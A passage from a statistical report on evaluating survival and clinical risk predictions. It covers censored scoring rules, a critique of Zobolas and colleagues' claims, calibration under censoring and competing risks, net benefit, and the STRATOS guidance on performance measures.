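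### When a forecast supplies its own weights

Calculating each model's weights from its own predictions fails badly in the exponential example. The table gives the expected CRPS when we fill in the missing outcomes from the true distribution and when we use the forecast instead. It also includes the Survival-CRPS and a corrected CRPS, explained below.

| Predicted rate | Survival-CRPS | Filled in from the truth | Filled in from the forecast | Corrected CRPS |
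|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.667 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 1 (true) | 0.208 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 1.5 | 0.195 | 0.533 | 0.405 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.583 | 0.375 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.667 | 0.367 | 0.243 |

When the weights are calculated from the forecast being scored, a forecast with an event rate three times too high scores better than one with the true rate. The high rate implies that most censored people have the event soon after follow-up ends, and the weights treat them as if they did. The forecast scores well because its predictions for these people are compared with outcomes derived from the same forecast.

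### Censoring the forecast first

Jonkers and colleagues leave the missing outcomes missing and apply the censoring to the forecast. Their method has three steps.

1. Choose a censoring time c and work out what the forecast implies about the record. It gives a probability to an event at each time up to c, and the remaining probability, Ŝ(c), to reaching c without an event.
2. Score this censored forecast against the actual record, using any ordinary proper score.
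3. If c is unknown, average the result over all the censoring times compatible with the record. For a censored person c is known. For someone with an event at time u, it could be any time from u onwards, and the censoring distribution says how likely each one is.

For a fixed censoring time c, the record is complete because "event-free at c" is one of the possible outcomes. An ordinary proper score therefore gives the censored version of the true distribution the best expected score. This holds for every c, so it also holds for the average over c, provided that censoring is independent given the predictors and the censoring distribution is correct. The same censoring distribution must be used for every forecast compared.

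Several known scores are special cases. With the log score, the loss for an event at u is −log f̂(u) whatever the censoring time would have been, so the averaging changes nothing and the result is the censored log score. With the Brier score, the result is the weighted Brier score multiplied by G(h), as described earlier. With the CRPS, a person with an event at time u has a loss of

∫₀ᵘ F̂(t)² dt + ∫ᵤ^∞ [G(t)/G(u)] (1 − F̂(t))² dt

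and a censored person has only the first integral. The Survival-CRPS lacks the factor G(t)/G(u), the probability that someone followed until u would also have been followed until t. The factor reduces the influence of recorded events at later times, to match the loss of people who would have been event-free. In the exponential example, it changes the expected score to 1/2 − 2/(2 + m) + 1/(1 + 2m), which is lowest at m = 1.

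Jonkers and colleagues tested their scores on simulated data with 1,000 people and four kinds of censoring. Under each kind, they compared the true distribution with four wrong forecasts. Their versions of the log score, Brier score, pinball loss and CRPS always ranked the true distribution first, and so did Yanagisawa's scores when the weights came from the true distribution. When the weights came from each forecast instead, only Yanagisawa's pinball loss always ranked the true distribution first. The ranked probability score ranked it second under two kinds of censoring and last under a third. For example, when follow-up ended at a fixed time by which half the events had occurred, the true distribution scored 1.684 and the best wrong forecast scored 1.467, where lower is better. The log score on a grid ranked the true distribution second under three kinds of censoring.

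The worst result came from a case that Jonkers and colleagues designed so that the score could be exploited. Half of all events happened around time 10 and half around time 20, and follow-up ended for 60% of people just before the first group of events. The wrong forecasts put at least 95% of their probability near time 20. The weights came from the forecasts themselves, so they counted almost every censored person as having a late event. The best of these forecasts scored better than the true distribution, with a ranked probability score of 4.60 compared with 6.25.

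All the new scores except the log score still depend on the censoring distribution. When Jonkers and colleagues estimated that distribution with a curve that wrongly ignored the predictors, the true survival distribution usually still scored best. In one case, though, the Brier score on a grid slightly favoured a forecast close to the truth (0.1273) over the truth itself (0.1279).

The same method can train models that predict several event times at once. Such a model may generate random event times without having a density that can be calculated, which rules out the log score. Jonkers and colleagues instead used the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several outcomes. It is the average distance between a generated outcome and the observed one, minus half the average distance between two generated outcomes. Before calculating these distances, they cut off the generated times at the point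 where the real follow-up ended. In a simulation with ten event times, the network trained this way scored 1.338, the same network trained as if censoring times were events scored 1.640, and the true distribution scored 1.313.

They also predicted two signs of acute kidney injury in intensive care patients, one based on blood creatinine and the other on urine output. The energy score fell from 43.4 with the naive training to 30.9 with the new method. The Brier score for predicting whether either sign would appear within 24 hours fell from 0.081 to 0.071. Follow-up ended when patients died or left intensive care, and both are likely to be related to how ill they were. Jonkers and colleagues accept that if the recorded predictors don't capture this relationship, the results describe prediction under that hospital's pattern of departures, not the risk patients would have faced had they stayed.

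### Beyond the longest follow-up

No score based on censored records can be used to check a prediction beyond the longest possible follow-up. Suppose follow-up in the exponential example always ended by year 2, when about 14% of people would still be event-free. Two forecasts could both be correct up to year 2, but one could put the event at 2.1 years for all the remaining people and the other at 20 years. Both forecasts imply the same distribution of records as the truth, so all three have the same expected score under every proper score in this section. However, the mean event time is 0.88 years under the first forecast and 3.30 years under the second, compared with a true mean of 1 year.

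Jonkers and colleagues prove that their scores, when built from strictly proper scores, identify the probability of an event by time t for people with given predictor values, whenever those people have some chance of follow-up beyond t. The records cannot support more than that. With two years of follow-up, researchers could check the median in the example, which is 0.69 years, but a mean survival time or a five-year risk would depend on an assumption about the curve after two years.

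This limit affected the Stanford predictions. The records covered about 27 years, so the study could not have followed anyone younger than 93 to age 120. For those patients, the log score could not directly penalize probability placed beyond 120, and the amount depended on the log-normal curve that the network had to use. When Avati and colleagues trained another network on the same records, with the assumption that everyone dies by 120 built into the log score, the average predicted probability of living past that age fell from 75% to 4.5%.

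## How the censored scores behave with short follow-up and small test sets

The censored Brier and log scores are strictly proper up to any horizon that people have some chance of reaching under observation, provided that censoring is independent and, for the Brier score, the weights are correct. Zobolas and colleagues dispute this in the 2026 version of their paper, arguing that both scores can favour wrong forecasts when a study ends before everyone has had the event, as nearly all medical studies do. Their theoretical argument seems to contain a mistake, but they also ran simulations of how often a wrong model beats the true one in test sets of different sizes, and these are still useful.

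### The claim about short follow-up

Let ε be the probability that a person neither has the event nor is censored, however long we wait. If 40% of people never have the event, 25% are never censored and the two are independent, ε is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Zobolas and colleagues interpret ε as the share of people who are still event-free when the study ends.

With p for the true risk at horizon h and G(h) for the probability of remaining uncensored until then, their result is that the predicted risk with the lowest expected censored Brier score is

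p / (1 − ε/G(h))

Zobolas and colleagues state the result for survival probabilities, where the best-scoring forecast is too low by pε/(G(h) − ε). If the true risk p is 40%, G(h) is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the best-scoring forecast of survival would be 50%, when true survival is 60%. At an early horizon with p at 10%, G(h) at 0.9 and the same ε, the best-scoring forecast of risk would be 11.25%, close to the true 10%. The error would therefore be worst at late horizons and under heavy censoring. They extend the result to the integrated Brier score and say that knowing the censoring distribution exactly would not help.

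### The people missing from the formula

The following objection is this report's own analysis, not a published correction. Suppose 100 people each have a five-year risk of 40% and a 50% chance of being followed for five years. At year 5, 30 people are event-free and still under observation, each with a weight of 2, for a total weight of 60. The recorded events have a total weight of 40, so they make up 40% of the combined weight, and the best forecast is the true risk of 40%.

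Now suppose that ten of those 30 people are still event-free and under observation when the study closes some years later. The formula leaves them out, even though the study recorded that all ten were event-free at year 5. The other 20 have a combined weight of 40, so events make up 40 of the total weight of 80, and the best forecast becomes 50%.

The ten people drop out because the paper calculates the expected score by integrating over event and censoring times, and the integral covers only finite times. In the theoretical set-up, these people have infinite event and censoring times. The paper's definition of the score still includes them, because it includes everyone whose observed time is later than h. They add q² × ε/G(h) to the expected score of a predicted risk q, which is the missing amount. Including them makes the expected score p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², as it would be without censoring.

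In a real study, every censoring time is finite because follow-up ends for everyone by the closing date. Under the paper's criterion, the score is strictly proper if either the event times or the censoring times are finite with probability one, so a closing date should be enough. The proof does not cover this case because it uses a smooth density for censoring times, which cannot represent a large group of people censored after exactly the same length of follow-up.

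Other work supports the standard result. Kvamme and Borgan's derivation requires only that G(h) be above zero, and Jonkers and colleagues allow follow-up to end at a fixed time. *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation* (2026) finds that several weighted estimators can recover survival probabilities within the follow-up period even when many events happen after it.

The paper's counterexample for the log score has the same gap. In the true distribution, 20% of people never have the event, 20% are never censored, and the remaining event and censoring times are exponential with a rate of 1. The wrong forecast puts the share who never have the event at 10%. Zobolas and colleagues calculate that its expected score is 0.0117 better than the true distribution's, but this leaves out the 4% of people who have neither an event nor a censoring time. If the study closes very late,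 each of them has a loss of −log 0.2 = 1.609 under the true distribution and −log 0.1 = 2.303 under the wrong forecast. Including them raises the wrong forecast's expected loss by 0.04 × 0.693 = 0.0277 relative to the true distribution's, so the true distribution scores better by 0.0160.

### Scoring at the closing date

In a simulation that seems to confirm their theory, Zobolas and colleagues ended follow-up at the 80th percentile of the true event times and used test sets of 10,000 people. At the latest of three evaluation times, a wrong model had a significantly better Brier score than the true one in 6.35% of runs, by about 0.027 on average. Chance is unlikely to explain this with test sets that large.

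A more likely explanation is that the score was often calculated at the end of follow-up. The latest evaluation time was the 90th percentile of the observed times, which include censoring times. If more than 10% of people are followed to the cut-off, that percentile is the cut-off. The score counts people as event-free only if their observed time is later than the evaluation time, and no observed time is later than the cut-off. Only people who had the event then contribute to the score, so a forecast of 100% scores best even though the true risk is 80%.

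The size of the difference fits this explanation. At the cut-off, the true model's expected score is 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 and a 100% forecast scores zero, so a wrong model can score better than the true model by at most 0.032. This explanation is an inference from the published design, and repeating the simulation at a fixed time shortly before the cut-off would test it. Counting people followed to the cut-off as event-free at that time, with matching weights, would also remove the problem.

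### Violations in small test sets

The main simulation set no end date for follow-up. Zobolas and colleagues drew event times, censoring times and a wrong forecast from three Weibull distributions with random parameters. They report 10,000 runs for each test-set size, each with 1,000 such triplets. A run counted as a violation if the wrong forecasts scored better on average than the truth by more than 0.0001 and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The table gives the share of runs with a violation when the weights came from the true censoring distribution.

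| People in test set | Brier, 10th percentile of observed times | Brier, median | Brier, 90th percentile | Integrated Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.6% | 7.4% | 12.1% | 4.3% |
| 25 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The censored log score had no violations at any size. Kaplan–Meier weights gave similar results to the true weights, with somewhat fewer violations at the 90th percentile (7.8% with ten people).

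These rates make more sense if each run kept one triplet and drew 1,000 test sets from it. Most randomly chosen forecasts are far from the truth, so their average score over 1,000 unrelated triplets would almost never be better than the truth's. If so, 44.6% is roughly the share of wrong models that score better on average than the truth in test sets of ten people.

Zobolas and colleagues attribute the violations to the people who would remain event-free and uncensored beyond the longest observed time. But their formula predicts almost no error at early times, when violations were most frequent. Small samples alone can't explain the violations either, because the expected score is the same for ten people as for 10,000 if the horizon is fixed in advance and the weights are correct.

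The evaluation times, however, were chosen from the test data. With ten observed times, the default method in R, the language used for the simulations, puts the 10th percentile nine tenths of the way from the shortest time to the second shortest, so exactly one person in ten has a shorter time. In the simple case of no censoring and uniformly distributed event times, the true risk at the chosen time averages 17%, although the observed event rate is always 10%. The true model then has an expected Brier score of 0.1065, while a model that predicts zero risk for everyone scores 0.1000. Any model that predicts events much later than they happen can therefore score better than the true model.

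With 25 people, the method picks a time by which three of them, or 12%, have had the event. The true risk averages 13%. The true model now scores 0.110 and the model that predicts no risk scores 0.120, which would explain why the violation rate falls so abruptly, from 44.6% to 4.8%. In the runs with ten people, the average winning margin of 0.0056 is also close to the 0.0065 in this simplified example.

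At the 90th percentile, the selection has the opposite effect. Nine of the ten people have had the event by the chosen time, but the true risk averages only 83%, so risks that are too high score better. Zobolas and colleagues predict an error in the same direction, so we can't use the late violations to decide which explanation is right.

Their plots do not settle the question either. One shows the predicted error growing with the estimated ε, but they calculated that error from their formula instead of measuring it from the scores. A result in their appendix also implies that their estimate of ε averages 1/(n + 1) in a test set of n people, whatever the distributions. Any problem that shrinks in larger samples would therefore appear to depend on ε.

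### Strict propriety and the power to separate models

In a small test set, the wrong model can often get a better score than the true risks, even when the score is strictly proper, because the expected difference is small compared with the random variation. In the population with known risks of 10% and 40%, a normal approximation suggests that the halved risks would have a better Brier score than the true risks in about 7% of test sets of 100 people, and a better log score in about 5%. If every risk were only a tenth too low, the wrong model would have the better Brier score in about 38% of test sets of that size, and in 17% of test sets of 1,000 people.

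Zobolas and colleagues studied this power to separate models in a second simulation. Event times followed a log-normal distribution, and the survival curves of two treatment groups crossed. They trained nine models on 1,000 people:

- a log-normal model of the correct form;
- log-logistic and Weibull models that were otherwise similar;
- three log-normal models that left out an interaction, a difference in spread between the groups, or both;
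- a Cox model, a random survival forest and a single Kaplan–Meier curve for everyone.

They then compared each model with the true survival curves on 100 test sets of 1,000 people. The share of people censored was 24% in one version and 64% in the other. Follow-up ended at time 10 in both.

The Brier score at time 5 separated the models poorly, especially under heavy censoring. This is partly because it uses only one point on each curve, so models with the same predictions at time 5 get the same score however much they differ at other times. Heavy censoring also left only about a tenth of people uncensored at time 5, so each person still under observation had a weight of nearly 10.

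The integrated Brier score ranked the models broadly by how far their curves were from the truth, but the scores of neighbouring models overlapped. The censored log score separated the models more clearly and varied less between test sets. For example, it separated two of the incomplete log-normal models that were about equally far from the truth, while their integrated Brier scores overlapped. The model of the correct form and the log-logistic model made such similar predictions that neither score could reliably separate them.

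Models close to the truth occasionally had a better integrated Brier score than the true curves, even with 1,000 test patients. Zobolas and colleagues attribute this to follow-up ending at time 10. But they stopped integrating at about 6.2 under light censoring and 3.4 under heavy censoring, when people could still be under observation. Chance alone can explain these cases. Both the integrated Brier score and the log score were less reliable with smaller test sets, and with 25 people or fewer, even the log score was sometimes better for a wrong model than for the true one.

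A score can separate models clearly without measuring the right thing. The random survival forest had a log score of 3.07, much worse than the Cox model's 2.03 and the Kaplan–Meier curve's 2.04, though the paper treats the three as similarly far from the true survival curves. The log score evaluates the predicted density, and a forest's survival curve can be roughly right while its slope jumps up and down. Whether such a large penalty is appropriate depends on whether anyone will use the predicted density.

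### Coarse time grids

To calculate the log score, Zobolas and colleagues estimated each model's density from the slope of its survival curve between points on a time grid. The full grid contained all 758 event times in the lightly censored training data. They then kept only some of these points and scored the models on test sets of 250 people.

| Survival curve | 2% of grid | 20% of grid | Full grid |
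|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, exact density | 1.500 | 1.502 | 1.501 |
| Truth, density from grid | 1.581 | 1.509 | 1.501 |
| Log-normal model of the correct form | 1.583 | 1.533 | 1.722 |
| Cox model | 2.006 | 1.809 | 2.032 |
| Kaplan–Meier curve | 2.010 | 1.817 | 2.041 |
| Random survival forest | 2.500 | 3.042 | 3.073 |

On the coarsest grid, the true distribution scored worse and the random forest scored much better. A coarser grid merges neighbouring intervals and averages their densities, which can hide errors in a jagged forecast. Suppose a model gives densities of 0.3 and 0.1 in two neighbouring intervals of equal length. If three quarters of the events fall in the first interval, the average loss is 1.48 with separate intervals and 1.61 after merging. If the events are evenly divided, the model's peak is spurious, and merging lowers the loss from 1.75 to 1.61.

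Averaging does not explain all the results in the table. The log-normal model has a smooth curve, so its density should hardly change between 20% of the grid and the full grid, yet its score rises from 1.53 to 1.72. Every fitted model except the random forest gets worse by about 0.2. Rounded survival probabilities could cause this, because dividing by very short intervals magnifies small errors, but the paper does not discuss that possibility. The change is similar for most models, so it barely affects their order, but it exaggerates their distance from the truth.

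Zobolas and colleagues found that model rankings were largely stable as long as every model used the same grid. But scores are not comparable between datasets with different amounts of censoring. With the same event times, the true distribution scored about 1.50 when 24% of people were censored and 0.68 when 64% were. The second score is lower because most people were censored while their predicted survival was still high, which gives a small loss.

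### Choosing a score and a horizon

Zobolas and colleagues recommend the censored log score, with a dense time grid shared by all models. They consider the integrated Brier score reliable if the test set has at least 50 to 100 people and the integration stops at the 80th to 90th percentile of observed follow-up. They therefore think earlier comparisons using the integrated score remain largely trustworthy. They advise against the Brier score at a single time, especially a late one.

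Stopping the integration early avoids the largest weights, so it is sensible even if their theory is wrong. But a percentile is not always a safe limit, because the 90th percentile can fall on the closing date. It is better to choose an earlier time, without looking at the test outcomes, and to check how many people were still under observation at that time.

A minimum of 50 to 100 people is also too simple a rule, because the number needed depends on how common the event is, how heavy the censoring is and how similar the models are. A confidence interval for the difference in scores is more informative than a fixed minimum.

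If doctors will use a model's five-year risks, the Brier score at five years evaluates those predictions directly, so the advice against using the Brier score at a single time goes too far. The score's low power in the simulation is a reason to collect more test data or to report the log score as well. A score for the whole survival curve may separate two models more clearly because of differences in year one that don't matter for the five-year decision.

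## How clinical risk models are judged

Before a hospital adopts a risk model developed elsewhere, researchers usually test it on new patients. If the predicted risks are wrong, the researchers need to know whether the risks are too high or too low, and for which patients. A strictly proper score doesn't show this, so they also draw calibration plots. They calculate net benefit to find out whether the model would improve decisions.

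### What a calibration plot adds to a score

Suppose one model predicts risks of 20% and 50% in the population with true risks of 10% and 40%, and another predicts 0% and 30%. Every prediction is off by 10 percentage points, so both models have an expected Brier score of 0.175, compared with 0.165 for the true risks. A third model correctly predicts 10% for the lower-risk half but predicts 54% for the higher-risk half, and its expected score also rounds to 0.175. The first model could lead to overtreatment and the second to undertreatment, while the third is wrong for only half the people. Murphy's miscalibration term doesn't distinguish them either, because it squares the errors before averaging them.

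A large error in predicted risks may be hard to notice from the Brier score. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated test sets of 300 people. In one setting, adding 10 percentage points to every true risk raised the median Brier score from 0.054 to 0.064. But the middle 95% of scores for the true risks ranged from 0.037 to 0.074 by chance alone, so a researcher who saw a score of 0.064 would have had no reason to suspect the model.

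A calibration plot would show this error as a curve about 10 percentage points below the diagonal. Predicted risk is on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, recommend drawing a smoothed curve from individual patients' data. Van Calster and colleagues also prefer a plot to a single number, because one model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones. They consider the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a traditional significance test, outdated. Researchers may mistake a non-significant result in a small study for good calibration, and a trivial error can be significant in a very large study.

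### Observed risk when follow-up is incomplete

Researchers need the observed risk among people with similar predictions to draw the calibration curve. With censored data, the simplest method is to divide patients into ten groups by predicted risk and calculate a Kaplan–Meier curve for each. A group's observed risk is one minus the height of its Kaplan–Meier curve at the horizon. This works if, within each group, the people who leave the study resemble those who stay. But the result depends on where researchers draw the group boundaries, as with the bins described earlier.

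Smoothed curves avoid the groups, but they need a value for every patient, including those whose outcome is unknown. One solution is to replace each outcome with a pseudo-observation, which measures how much that patient contributes to the overall estimate. If R is the estimated risk for all n patients and R₋ᵢ is the estimate without patient i, the pseudo-observation is

n × R − (n − 1) × R₋ᵢ

In the earlier example of 100 people, 20 died within three years, 40 left the study at that point, and 10 of the remaining 40 died by year five. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the five-year risk was 40%.

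| What the study recorded | People | Estimated risk without one of them | Pseudo-observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died by year 3 | 20 | 39.39% | 1.00 |
| Left at year 3 | 40 | 40.15% | 0.25 |
| Died between years 3 and 5 | 10 | 38.62% | 1.77 |
| Alive at year 5 | 30 | 40.66% | −0.26 |

The people who left each get a pseudo-observation of 0.25, the proportion of those still followed after year three who died by year five. The later deaths get values above 1 because they also represent deaths among people who left. A value of −0.26 cannot be one person's risk, but the 100 values average exactly 0.40. Researchers then plot a smoothed average of the pseudo-observations against the predicted risks. When the pseudo-observations come from a single Kaplan–Meier curve for everyone, this method assumes that censoring does not depend on the predictors.

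Another method is to fit a flexible survival model with the predicted risk as its only predictor, and plot the risk that this second model estimates. With either method, researchers must choose how much to smooth. Too little smoothing makes the curve follow chance variation, and too much can hide real errors.

### Deaths from other causes

Kaplan–Meier estimates are misleading when another event can prevent the one of interest. Suppose 100 women have had breast cancer. In the first year 20 die of other causes, and in the second year the cancer returns in 20 of the remaining 80. The two-year risk of recurrence is 20%. If we treat the deaths as censoring, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 20 in 80, or 25%, because the method assumes that the women who died could still have had a recurrence.

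A doctor here needs the cumulative incidence, the probability that the event happens by the horizon and before any competing event. The Aalen–Johansen estimator is the standard way to estimate it. For each period, it multiplies the probability of having had neither event so far by the probability of then having the event of interest in that period, and adds up the products. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20.

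*Validation of prediction models in presence of competing risks* (van Geloven, Giardiello and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, an internationally recommended model, in 8,654 patients aged 70 or older. The average predicted five-year risk was 34%. The observed risk seemed to be 28% when researchers treated deaths as censoring, but the cumulative incidence, which accounts for deaths as competing events, was 19%. In the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, the model predicted 89%, and the two estimates of observed risk were 81% and 52%. Earlier tests had ignored deaths and so missed most of the overestimation. The C-index changed much less between the two methods, from 0.82 to 0.79, so a study that reported only discrimination would have given little sign of the overestimation.

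### A breast cancer model tested on new patients

van Geloven and colleagues work through a full validation in their paper, which they wrote for STRATOS, an international initiative that publishes guidance on observational studies. The model predicts the five-year risk that breast cancer will return in older women, using age, tumour size, whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes, and hormone receptor status. They tested it on 1,000 Dutch women aged 70 or older who had surgery after a diagnosis between 2003 and 2009. Within five years, the study recorded 103 recurrences and 187 deaths without recurrence.

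| Measure | Lower 95% confidence limit | Estimate | Upper 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Scaled Brier score | 1.6% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| AUC at five years | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| C-index up to five years | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope | 0.84 | 1.22 | 1.60 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.36 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

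The average predicted risk was 14%, so a ratio of 0.81 means that the observed risk was about 11%. The calibration intercept points the same way. In survival data, researchers calculate it on a different scale from the logistic one described earlier, and an intercept of −0.15 turns a predicted risk of 14% into

1 − 0.86^exp(−0.15) = 12%

The evidence for overestimation is weak because one confidence interval barely excludes perfect calibration and the other includes it. The slope suggests the predictions were slightly too close together, but its interval is too wide for a firm conclusion. With 103 recurrences, the study had about half the 200 events recommended earlier for assessing moderate calibration.

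A Brier score of 0.09 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.10 from forecasting 11% for everyone. The scaled score of 5.7% shows how small the improvement is more clearly. The calibration plot showed that the predictions were too high mainly among women at low predicted risk, which neither score reveals. If doctors treat only women with a predicted risk above 20%, changing a prediction from 8% to 5% would not affect treatment, but an error of the same size near 20% could.

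### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold c. As in Hand's calculation, an unnecessary treatment (a false positive) has a loss of c, and a missed event (a false negative) has a loss of 1 − c. With these losses, c is the best threshold for a doctor who knows the true risks.

Let D(c) be the average cost per patient at threshold c. The Brier score is twice the integral of D(c) over all thresholds:

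Brier score = 2 ∫₀¹ D(c) dc

To prove this, take one patient with predicted risk q. If the patient has the event, the doctor makes a mistake whenever the threshold is above q. Adding up the cost over those thresholds gives

2 ∫_q¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²

If the patient does not have the event, the doctor makes a mistake whenever the threshold is below q, and the total is

2 ∫₀^q c dc = q²

These are the two Brier losses, and averaging over patients gives the result.

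Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, present this as a special case of a general result by Schervish. Any proper score that gives no loss to a correct forecast of 0% or 100% is a weighted sum of these costs over thresholds. Such a score is strictly proper if and only if almost every threshold has a positive weight. The weights are the function w described earlier, so the log score gives much more weight than the Brier score to thresholds near 0 and 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, omit the factor of 2 from the Brier formula, which doesn't change how models rank.

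For the true risks in the two-group population, thresholds below 10% contribute 0.0075 to the Brier score, thresholds from 10% to 40% contribute 0.0675, and thresholds above 40% contribute 0.09. More than half of the total of 0.165 comes from thresholds at which the doctor would treat nobody. That part is the same for the halved risks, which also never exceed 40%, so it cancels when we compare the two scores. The difference of 0.021 comes entirely from thresholds between 5% and 10% and between 20% and 40%, where doctors using the halved risks would not treat people they should treat.

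### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed net benefit in 2006 as a way to judge a model at one threshold. It is the proportion of patients whom the model correctly selects for treatment, minus a weighted proportion whom it selects unnecessarily:

net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the threshold. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) derives the weight from the value of each outcome. A doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating a patient whose risk is t, so t times the benefit of a needed treatment equals (1 − t) times the harm of an unnecessary one. The ratio of harm to benefit is therefore t/(1 − t).

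In the breast cancer study, van Geloven and colleagues used a risk threshold of 20%, which means accepting up to four unnecessary treatments for each needed one. Per 1,000 women, the model selected 34 who would have a recurrence and 81 who would not. The net benefit was 34 − 81/4, or about 14 per 1,000, which is as good as finding 14 women who need treatment without treating anyone unnecessarily. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero, while treating everyone in this study would have a net benefit of about −109 per 1,000, because nearly nine in ten women would not have a recurrence.

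Since doctors and patients differ over the best threshold, researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of reasonable values, which gives a decision curve. At any one threshold, net benefit and average cost rank models identically, because

D(t) = (1 − t) × (m − net benefit)

where m is the overall event rate. Net benefit is therefore proper but not strictly proper. At a threshold of 20%, a prediction of 21% leads to the same treatment as a prediction of 90%.

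### The objection to the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that researchers should not use the Brier score to decide which test or model doctors should use. In their example, 20% of patients have a disease that is fatal if missed but curable with a fairly harmless treatment, so a low risk threshold for treatment makes sense. They consider a specific test (sensitivity 50%, specificity 95%), a sensitive test (sensitivity 95%, specificity 50%), and four models that rank patients equally well (AUC 0.75) but differ in calibration.

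| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
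| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Model that severely underestimates risk | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |

The sensitive test is clearly the better choice for this disease, but it has a much worse Brier score. Similarly, the model that underestimates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it, but a lower net benefit at all three thresholds.

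The scores in the table treat a positive test as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as a forecast of 0%, which is harsh. Assel and colleagues therefore also replaced each forecast with the actual disease rate among patients with that result. The gap shrank, but the specific test still had the better score, 0.117 compared with 0.139.

The two tests have the same net benefit at a threshold of 20%. The sensitive test is better at lower thresholds and the specific test at higher ones. If doctors simply act on the test result, the specific test is therefore better at four fifths of all possible thresholds. It gets the better Brier score because the threshold formula gives all thresholds the same weight. This is consistent with strict propriety, because two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

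Assel and colleagues also point to a comparison of rules for diagnosing Zika infection. A rule with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 58% had a much worse Brier score than one with a sensitivity of 29% and a specificity of 97%. Someone who chose the second rule for its better Brier score would miss seven in ten infections.

### Replies to the objection

Part of the disagreement is about what the Brier score is for. Hoessly replies that it measures how close predictions are to the true probabilities, not how useful they are in the clinic. Assel and colleagues largely agree. They accept that the score measures the overall quality of predictions, and say they use it in the early stages of building models. They object when a model is recommended to doctors because it has the lowest Brier score.

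Zhu and colleagues instead change the weights. Their weighted Brier score gives more weight to the thresholds that doctors are likely to use, but some weight to all the others, so it remains strictly proper. It also allows patients to have different thresholds, whereas net benefit at a single threshold assumes that everyone should have the same one. For example, the best threshold for cancer surgery might be 10% for younger patients, who have more to gain, and 20% for older ones. With a predicted risk of 15%, a younger patient would have surgery and an older one would not.

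To use the weighted score, researchers have to specify a whole distribution of thresholds. Flores and colleagues think that this asks too much of them, and propose giving equal weight to every threshold between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and none to the rest. Let q′ be the prediction after moving any value outside this range to the nearer limit, and let y′ be the outcome after the same adjustment. The average cost over the range is then

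[average of (y − q′)² − average of (y − y′)²] / (2(b − a))

If doctors act on the results of the two tests above, the average loss between thresholds of 5% and 20% is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one. Restricting the thresholds to this range therefore reverses the ranking that Assel and colleagues objected to.

Flores and colleagues apply the method to breast cancer prediction models that doctors could use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended risk thresholds for taking it range from 1.66% to 3%. One model, built with the machine-learning method XGBoost and adjusted for a threshold of 2%, had the worst Brier score of the four tested, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. But it had the best restricted Brier score over the recommended range, 0.00055 compared with 0.00066.

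That result is a good reason to consider the adjusted model for decisions about tamoxifen, but not for telling women their risk. The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper, and it is the same for predictions of 4% and 40% because both are above the upper limit. The choice of model also depends on the range of thresholds, since the adjusted model ranks last when all thresholds are included.

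### The STRATOS guidance

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for STRATOS in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. Their guidance covers models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, though they expect many of its principles to apply to survival data as well.

They rated each measure on two criteria: whether it is proper, and whether it assesses either statistical performance alone or the value of decisions with suitable weights for each kind of mistake. Seventeen measures met both criteria and 14 met one. Only the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, met neither. It is improper at most thresholds, and it leaves out, without justification, people whom the model correctly classifies as low risk.

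The guidance recommends that every study report four things:

- the AUC;
- a calibration plot;
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted risks, separately for people with and without the event.

The Brier and log scores are not on this list, although the guidance rates both as strictly proper. Van Calster and colleagues call them acceptable but not essential. They argue that assessing discrimination and calibration separately is often more informative because it suggests what to fix. They also find the values of overall scores hard to interpret.

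These reasons make sense for a study of one model that doctors might use. They are weaker when researchers are choosing between several models, since one may have the highest AUC and another the best calibration plot. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that overall proper scores are more useful when comparing and selecting models.

### The ovarian tumour case

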